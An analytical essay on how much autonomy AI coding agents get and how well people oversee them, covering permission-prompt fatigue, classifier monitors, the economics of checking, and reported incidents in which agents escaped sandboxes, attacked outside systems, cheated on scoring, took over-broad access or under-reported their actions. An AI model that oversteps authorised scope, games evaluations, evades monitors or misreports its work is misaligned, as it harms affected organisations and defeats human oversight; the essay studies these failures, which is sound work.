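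Anthropic's March test suggests that a person is better placed than a classifier to catch one kind of mistake. The test used 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer the user's consent from the conversation, whereas the person who made the request knows what she meant.

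The planted commands couldn't show this advantage, because they were clearly dangerous and unrelated to what the tester wanted. Some of Anthropic's 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop an agent that goes too far. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, but it defends the new default on the grounds that few people review that carefully.

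### Careful with code, less careful with actions

People who check an agent's code thoroughly may still approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

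Checking the code doesn't make up for this. An agent could read the file that contains the shop's payment keys, send it to an outside website, and then fix the double charge perfectly. A colleague who reviewed the fix would see no sign of the leak. The developers were most careful about access to secrets and other sensitive files, but 21 per cent still often let agents read them without close review. For access to the internet and other outside services, the figure was 36 per cent.

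Developers who granted agents more autonomy also reviewed the agents' actions less closely. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers granted in 11 development activities with their approval habits for seven types of action, and found a reliable link in 48 of the 77 combinations. The links were weak to moderate, and there were none for low-risk activities such as documentation. The researchers found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy used more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Developers who require few approvals may therefore also be the least attentive when an agent does ask for one.

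Autonomy in this survey depended much more on the developer than on the activity. If approval habits vary as much from person to person, a company that requires its staff to approve commands will get real oversight from some of them and almost none from others, even though their computers have the same settings.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't approve actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, but a difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers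 did. Training that only describes what can go wrong is therefore unlikely to make approval much more careful.

Developers reported their own behavior at a single point in time, so the results can't show that granting autonomy makes people less attentive. Someone who trusts agents may both grant them more autonomy and review their actions less closely. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can also be sensible, and the researchers didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. They also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because respondents answered suspiciously fast. But the results agree with Anthropic's experiment on the main point, and Wu and colleagues had no product to defend.

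### Why attention fades

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something as it keeps happening. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which users paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Wu and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues (2015), which found that warnings whose appearance changes cause less habituation. Permission prompts for coding agents mostly look alike, and approving them nearly always turns out well, so programmers have less and less reason to read them.

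Some of this inattention is reasonable. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes ten seconds, a programmer would spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous request. Most people would rather take the risk, particularly if they underestimate it.

Reading approval prompts more closely wouldn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

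Engineers studied similar problems in factories and cockpits long before coding agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that when a machine takes over a job, the people who used to do it may have to watch over the machine instead, which can be more difficult than the work it took from them. A programmer who writes the payment fix herself knows why each command is necessary, but if she only approves commands, she has to reconstruct the agent's reasons line by line.

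In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on two ways people rely too much on machines. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it mainly occurs when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is a tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own judgement, either by overlooking a problem the machine didn't point out or by following a wrong recommendation. Both affect experts as well as beginners. A programmer is complacent if she approves an agent's request while answering her email. If she reads the request but approves it because the agent says some records are duplicates, without checking them, that is automation bias.

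AI agents strongly influenced experts' choices in an Anthropic experiment from October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable answers. The researchers secretly told each agent to favour one answer, picked at random, and to argue for it without misrepresenting the data. The analysts chose the agent's favourite 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected without its influence.

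The agent often swayed analysts who already had an opinion. When it argued against a preference an analyst had already expressed, the analyst switched in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when the agent agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15 per cent acknowledged where they came from. About half of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

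TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the researchers had told the agents to persuade, and that every option was defensible, so accepting a good argument wasn't necessarily a failure of judgement. The agent also had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. 54 per cent of the analysts recommended extending the programme to all farms when the agent favoured it, against 36 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative. The experiment doesn't show how many analysts would have accepted a bad method, but its results cast doubt on the hope that expertise alone will make a person an independent check on an agent.

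### Plans, diffs and interruptions

Manual mode grants an agent very little autonomy, but the agent exercises much more if its user approves most dangerous commands. Auto mode grants more autonomy because the agent doesn't have to wait for the user. If the classifier stops most dangerous commands, though, fewer of them run without an effective check. A company that switches from careless manual approval to auto mode could therefore grant its agent more autonomy while reducing the autonomy the agent exercises in the most dangerous cases.

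People can still contribute, mainly when they can see what a decision is about. A plan shows the user the purpose of the work before the agent starts. It also lets her answer questions that a classifier can't answer reliably, such as whether the agent may touch the live database. The high rejection rate suggests that users take this opportunity. But the analysts' experience suggests that users may also adopt the agent's framing, so they might not ask about the live database if the plan never mentions it.

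Diffs show people which lines an agent has added or removed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. The diffs may not cause the extra care, since conscientious people probably do both. Diffs get harder to use as agents produce more code. In the survey, 55 per cent of respondents found large changes difficult to review, and half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A bad edit is easy to reverse if someone notices it before it reaches customers, but a leaked payment key is harder to undo.

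Interrupting an agent works best for correcting its direction. In the same survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A user usually has several minutes to notice that an agent has misunderstood a repair, but a command that deletes a table of payments may take less than a second.

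People might read a few well-placed questions more carefully than requests to approve every step. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single confirmation at the end. That preference doesn't show whether intermediate confirmations help people catch errors. Two-thirds of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. For the payment bug, the agent might ask the programmer whether a second charge on the same day always counts as a duplicate, then ask for approval before issuing any refund. A sandbox and a classifier could handle the other commands, and she would have a reason to read both questions.

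## Why might people oversee a more capable agent less?

A programmer has less reason to read an agent's requests if the agent rarely makes mistakes, so an agent's exercised autonomy could rise with its capability even if the developer didn't change its design. As Feng and colleagues point out, a developer can make a capable agent ask before every action. But the user decides how much thought to give each request.

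### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an action pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

As an invented example, suppose the online shop's coding agent gets 2 per cent of its actions wrong, the programmer would catch half of these errors by reading every request, and each error she misses costs the shop $200. Each check then saves $2 on average, so if reading a request takes $1 of her time, she should read them all. A better agent would make fewer errors, so each check would save less and might no longer be worth her time.

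| Situation | Error rate | Chance of catching an error | Loss per error | Average saving per check | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 2% | 0.5 | $200 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Better agent | 0.5% | 0.5 | $200 | $0.50 | No |
| Better agent with access to more valuable data | 0.5% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $2.50 | Yes |
| The same, but the programmer's attention slips | 0.5% | 0.05 | $1,000 | $0.25 | No |

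The 0.05 in the last row is about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands late in a session. At that rate, reading requests isn't worth the programmer's time, even when an error would cost $1,000. This doesn't mean the shop should drop the check, because it would be worth $2.50 if the programmer were paying attention.

The shop can suffer more errors in total from the better agent. Suppose the older agent takes 1,000 actions a week and makes 20 errors, of which the programmer catches ten. The better agent makes five errors per 1,000 actions, so if it took the same number of actions, the shop would suffer fewer errors even if nobody checked. But if the better agent takes 4,000 actions a week, it makes 20 errors, and without checks the shop suffers all of them, twice as many as before. Checking every action would still lose money, because it would cost $4,000 and prevent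 $2,000 of losses. The shop might reasonably accept the extra errors in return for four times as much work.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a similar rule into a model of a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. If the AI's failure rate fell from the 35 per cent in the paper's example to 5 per cent, the formula implies that a worker would have to be seven times as good at spotting errors, on the model's scale, before any checking was worth her effort. Small differences in skill can also lead workers to make quite different choices.

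The worker in this model weighs her own costs and benefits, which differ from her employer's. If the programmer would bear only $50 of a $200 loss, checking the older agent is worth $0.50 to her and $2 to the shop, so she would stop checking while the shop still wanted her to continue. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, since it can happen without laziness or misplaced trust.

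### How people judge the error rate

Few people calculate whether checking is worthwhile at a permission prompt, but they seem to respond to the same considerations. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked its work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One described checking its work at first, then stopping once it was doing well. Others checked less without deciding to, including one who said that when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the output.

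Users also have to estimate an agent's error rate from the errors they notice. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

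People could overestimate how much a better agent has improved if they judge it by the errors they notice. Suppose the older agent made 20 errors in 1,000 actions, 15 of them obvious, while the new one makes five, one of them obvious. The user sees errors fall from 15 to one, but silent errors have only fallen from five to four. She has good reason to check less often, but not nearly as much as she thinks. It is not known whether better models lose their obvious errors faster than their silent ones, though it seems likely when developers train them to pass tests.

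### Who decides when the agent knows more

The person with the right to make a decision often doesn't control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less and has reasonably similar aims will approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority. A programmer who approves an agent's repair without having read any of the files involved is in the same position as the boss.

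Their model shows how much a boss should find out for herself. She keeps investigating until the cost of a little more investigation equals:

(1 − αe) × B

A supervisor's gain from investigating projects herself is (1 − αe)B, where B is her gain from the best available project, e is the probability that her subordinate has worked out what each project would yield, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Suppose α is 0.8. If a more capable subordinate raises e from 0.5 to 0.9, her gain from investigating falls from 0.6B to 0.28B. It also falls when their aims agree more closely, which raises α. A larger B makes her investigate more.

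Aghion and Tirole also find that a boss learns less about each proposal when she has more subordinates or less time. A programmer who runs five agents at once is likely to give each one less attention than she would give a single agent, however capable the agents are.

A boss's reasons for approving a subordinate's proposal unread apply only partly to AI agents. In the basic model, even a project that suits the subordinate better than the boss brings her some profit on average, so she gains by approving it without knowing the details. That assumption fits poorly when an agent proposes a script that might delete live payment records, and a programmer who can't tell what the script does should refuse it or ask. The model also assumes that subordinates show more initiative when the boss interferes less, which gives her a reason to hold back. A coding agent has no obvious need for this encouragement.

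Better AI can also lead the person working alongside it to make less effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled an organisation that assigns a decision to either a human employee or an AI system. The employee has to work to find out which option is best, and this is worthwhile only if it might affect the decision. The more reliable the AI is, the less the employee's findings matter. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), where Athey teaches, compares the risk to falling asleep at the wheel.

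In their model, an organisation that needs the employee's effort may therefore do better to leave the decision with the employee, or even to invest less in making the AI reliable. Few shops would choose a less reliable coding agent to keep their programmers alert, but a shop could get some of the same benefit by asking the programmer to write down her own diagnosis of the payment bug before she sees the agent's. The model is theoretical, so it shows why effort might fall but not how far it falls in real workplaces.

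### The automation conundrum

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that a programmer who stops reading requests may find it harder to start again when the stakes rise than the checking rule implies. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017), a review of automation research, describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its overseers become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the society that published her review, Endsley attributes this to complacency, excessive trust and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

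The conundrum links the second and fourth rows of the table. The programmer stops checking the agent's work because the agent is good, and after some months she no longer knows how the payment code works. When the shop gives the agent access to more valuable data, she starts reading it again but catches far fewer errors than she used to.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, suggests that the problem may be worse for intelligent agents that can work independently but still need supervision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. They cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that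 careless approvals could become training data for later models, creating a feedback loop. Much of the evidence in this position paper concerns AI use in general, so it doesn't show that people lose these skills faster with a more capable agent.

Pilots and drivers may have only seconds to take over, but a programmer can often undo a bad edit the next morning, so the conundrum matters most for actions that nobody can reverse. Better automation can also leave the shop better off even if the programmer catches a smaller share of failures. If an older agent failed 100 times a year and she prevented the damage in 50 cases, the shop suffered damage from the other 50. If a new agent fails ten times and she prevents the damage only once, the shop suffers damage from nine. It would be worse off only if those nine did more harm than the earlier 50.

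### Commercial pressure

A company also loses the work its agent could have done while waiting for human checks. The loss is larger with a more capable agent, which can do more in the same time. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode, which it says makes it more practical to leave models built for long jobs, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). A manager whose team ships 40 a week may expect ten more from switching to auto mode, even if the figure partly reflects which teams adopted it. To keep manual approval, she would have to believe that it prevents enough harm to outweigh the ten lost pull requests, and she can't see the harm it prevents.

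People may stop following strict approval rules. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely.

Managers can also raise output targets without adding people to check the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review.

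By April 2026, the number of pull requests per developer had grown to 1.8 times its earlier level, and the number that reversed an earlier change had grown to 1.4 times. Reversals had become rarer per pull request but more common overall, like the better agent's errors in the invented shop. But a mistake is reversed only if somebody notices it, and people may notice fewer mistakes when they review less.

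Complacency doesn't seem to be the main reason oversight fell at this company. After the order, reviewers commented about 9 per cent more on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones, and the AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance. The people who still reviewed AI-written code were apparently working harder at it, but there were too few of them. This evidence is correlational and comes from one company, but it suggests that human oversight can shrink without anyone trusting the agent more.

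Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The same paper describes developers who insist that people must remain accountable at every step, so there is no industry consensus on this.

Competition may push other firms in StrongDM's direction. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on scarce experts and often slow feedback. This gives firms an incentive to deploy unchecked work, and hidden risks build up.

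*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models competing firms that can pay for verification and finds that competition doesn't necessarily lead them to buy too little of it. In the version without a risk that all firms share, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. With a shared risk, society gains if firms move some of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Too little checking is therefore a stronger concern when one firm's unchecked agent can harm others, for instance by leaking a password to a system they all use.

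### What would count against this account

People might check a more capable agent just as carefully if they also trusted it with more important work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that physicians still review AI-written patient summaries because mistakes could hurt someone. Lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have punished other lawyers for submitting invented citations. Such penalties also bring the worker's own loss from a mistake closer to the loss it causes everyone else.

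These examples show that high stakes can keep people checking, but not that they check as well as they used to. The courts had punished those lawyers because someone hadn't checked. Stronger evidence would be a record of how many errors physicians catch as the systems they review become more accurate.

A company or a law could also require the same oversight no matter how good the agent became. But a rule that a person must approve every payment fix preserves only formal authority. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, a paper on the EU's AI Act, warns that human oversight can create a false sense of security if the people responsible for it systematically fail. A better rule would protect the quality of the check by limiting how many changes each reviewer handles or testing reviewers with planted errors. If reviewers under such a rule caught as many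 errors after a model upgrade as before, the upgrade would not have reduced their oversight.

Checking could also become cheaper. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Suppose a tool listed exactly which records a script would delete, and this cut the cost of reading a request from $1 to $0.25. Checking the better agent would then be worthwhile at the original stakes, since each check saves $0.50.

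Automated reviewers may be cheaper still, so an agent's actions could get more review overall even as people do less of it. The company that ordered its developers to double their output may be an example, since AI review there expanded far more than human review shrank. The added review would help little if the AI reviewers missed the same errors as the agent, or if the decision depended on something only a person knew, such as which customers the shop had promised a refund.

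Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning programmers to an older or a newer model with the same permission settings. After several weeks, they would plant the same silent defects in both groups' code. If the programmers using the newer model caught just as many, its capability would not have weakened their oversight, at least over that period.

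## Can an agent act beyond the autonomy it was given?

Calling autonomy a setting assumes that the agent stays within the level people choose. A programmer who tells her coding agent to ask before issuing refunds has reduced its autonomy only if it asks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents went further than anyone intended, including some in which the agents broke into other organisations' computers.

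### Intended, stated and enforced limits

Suppose the programmer at the online shop wants her agent to fix a bug that charges customers twice. She has a rough idea of what an acceptable fix looks like, she has told the agent not to touch the refunds table, and she runs it in a sandbox without network access. Her intentions, her instructions and the sandbox each limit the agent in a different way, so it can exceed one limit while it stays within the others.

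| What the agent does | What it oversteps | Has it exceeded its granted autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the double charges by refusing every customer's second purchase of the day | Her intentions, since nothing she said or set up rules this out | No |
| Edits the refunds table, which the software allows | Her instructions | Yes |
| Gets out of the sandbox and contacts an outside server | The technical limit | Yes |

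The agent in the first row may have misunderstood the job. Ignoring an instruction takes no skill, so a weak agent could do what the agent in the second row does. Escaping a sandbox usually takes skill, so capability matters most when the limits are technical.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access, apart from an internal service for installing software. It intended each agent to work alone.

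According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, left messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to its offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

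These agents overstepped all three limits. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and at most six that considered it. A few agents refused to take part.

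In one case, an agent paused because it wasn't authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. The second agent wasn't the first agent's user in Feng and colleagues' sense, because it hadn't assigned the task. Requiring an agent to wait for approval offers little protection if the agent accepts approval from anyone.

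The agents had little to gain from the attack. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and some tasks were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, and submitting them would have been enough, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they got them. These agents wrongly believed that it would, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

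OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the models cheating to get better scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from one another. It found that some of this behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

The company also blames its own testing setup, which lacked several safeguards that customers' agents have, such as automated review of risky actions. In later tests, it found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

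Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of the problem. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was.

METR's account supports OpenAI's description of what the agents did but can't confirm the explanation, because the investigators agreed to leave out the effect of safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training. The hundredfold figure therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

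### Anthropic's open test environments

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was asked to find a flag by attacking a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but didn't limit where Claude could look. The environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's case, in which the agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get online.

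| Model | What it did | What happened when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | It recognised this in every run and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems | It considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
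| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people want). That fairly describes how the runs began. "You have no internet access" describes the environment and doesn't forbid anything, so an agent that finds itself online has discovered a mistake in the prompt. Neither the instructions nor the software ruled out the real companies as targets, although nobody intended Claude to attack them.

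Anthropic's explanation is less convincing for what happened later. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached a live system, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish its package, and Anthropic itself says this behaviour fell short of what it wants, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. A better prompt might have prevented both incidents, but a more cautious model would have stopped even with the faulty prompt.

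The newest of the three models behaved best, which gives Anthropic some hope that more advanced models will respond better. But the company warns against firm conclusions because the three incidents involved different tasks and weren't a controlled comparison.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and use in ChatGPT and Codex for complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

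In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also reported its actions less reliably than its predecessor, so a user who checks only the agent's summary may never learn that it exceeded its scope.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. With the payment bug, for example, the programmer wants her agent to keep going when a test fails but to stop when the database refuses it access, although either obstacle keeps it from finishing the job. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline.

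More capable models aren't always more likely to exceed their authorised scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, was better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within security boundaries and its authorised scope. But the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings may be right, since they come from different tests. A model could ask permission more often in ordinary work and still be more likely to exceed its authorisation when its task is to attack something.

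### Oversteps in ordinary work

Agents also overstep outside hacking tests. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked for read-only billing access and Claude chose a role with full control of an account. Anthropic also describes two other actions that auto mode blocked inside the company.

In one incident, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In the other, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

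Claude already had enough access to attempt these actions without defeating any security measure. The upload mostly went against what any employee would have wanted, while the billing case also went beyond a stated request. Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the benefits of auto mode, so they don't show how often its agents overstep or how often the classifier fails to catch it.

In the failed upload, and on a larger scale in the impossible ExploitGym tasks, an agent couldn't finish its work in the expected way and tried a route nobody had approved. Limits on an agent's scope may therefore need the strongest enforcement just after something has gone wrong.

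### A setting or a prediction?

One reading of these cases is that the developers configured the agents badly. Anthropic left internet access open and OpenAI left its usual safeguards off, so both could have prevented much of the harm without making their models less capable. On this view, autonomy is still a matter of design.

There is good evidence that configuration matters. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when Codex had full access, but 5.83 per cent of the time when Auto-review checked its requests. The model was the same, so the review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

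The same tests show that the model matters too. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Still, two agents with similarly loose settings behaved very differently, so a company could have learned little from the settings alone about how easily an outsider could take control.

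OpenAI's case is also hard to describe as a simple mistake in the settings, because the company had isolated the agents, told them which method to use, and tested the sandbox. The arrangement resembles Feng and colleagues' exception for level 5 agents in closed environments. The ExploitGym agents ran for days without a person to consult, in an environment that OpenAI believed was closed, but whether it was closed depended on what the agents could do.

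This supports a second reading, in which the level of autonomy people set is partly a prediction about how the agent will behave. A sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. Capability alone doesn't make an agent try to escape, since that also depends on its training and situation, but it affects whether an attempt succeeds. A developer who moves a new model into an old sandbox is therefore relying on a prediction they may never have tested.

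Safeguards can make the prediction more reliable, but even a low failure rate matters when there are many agents. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents would attack outside systems without safeguards, and that safeguards cut this to 0.1 per cent. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still attack. In July, the agents also shared their discoveries with one another, so a few could have given many others the means to do the same.

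The second reading is more convincing, though it doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, since a designer can still choose how an agent is meant to operate. But an agent that departs from its design could be correctly certified at level 4 and still take risky actions without asking its approver. Anyone relying on the level needs evidence that the limits hold for that particular model, and a way to notice when they don't.

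Using other models to watch for violations also has problems. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was malicious. A reviewer like this might miss the violations that come with a plausible justification.

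Someone also has to act on a monitoring alert. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but that the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that its staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert counted as severe.

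Outside evidence could help show how far configuration is to blame. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. If more capable models exceeded their scope more often under identical settings, better configuration alone would be a much weaker remedy.

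## Should a more capable agent get more autonomy or more oversight?

When an online shop gets a better coding agent, a programmer there wants to let it work alone, but her colleague wants tighter controls because the shop is about to let the agent issue refunds. The shop may be able to satisfy both, because the programmer mostly objects to approving every action, while her colleague mostly wants firm limits, monitoring and records.

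### When human corrections make things worse

A programmer has less reason to check a more capable agent's work. Her attention is limited, and if she spends it on test runs, she has less left for deciding which customers should get refunds.

Her case for stepping back is even stronger if her corrections make the work worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people working alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

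The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Two experiments with the same design show the difference. In one, people identified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In the other, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human corrections will make results worse on more and more tasks as agents improve.

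The same pattern holds for newer systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

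These experiments show more about teamwork than about oversight. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's advice and then made every final decision. That seems a poor arrangement when the AI is better than the person. But a supervisor who is worse than the agent on average can still do her job if she recognises the few occasions when it is about to do something seriously wrong.

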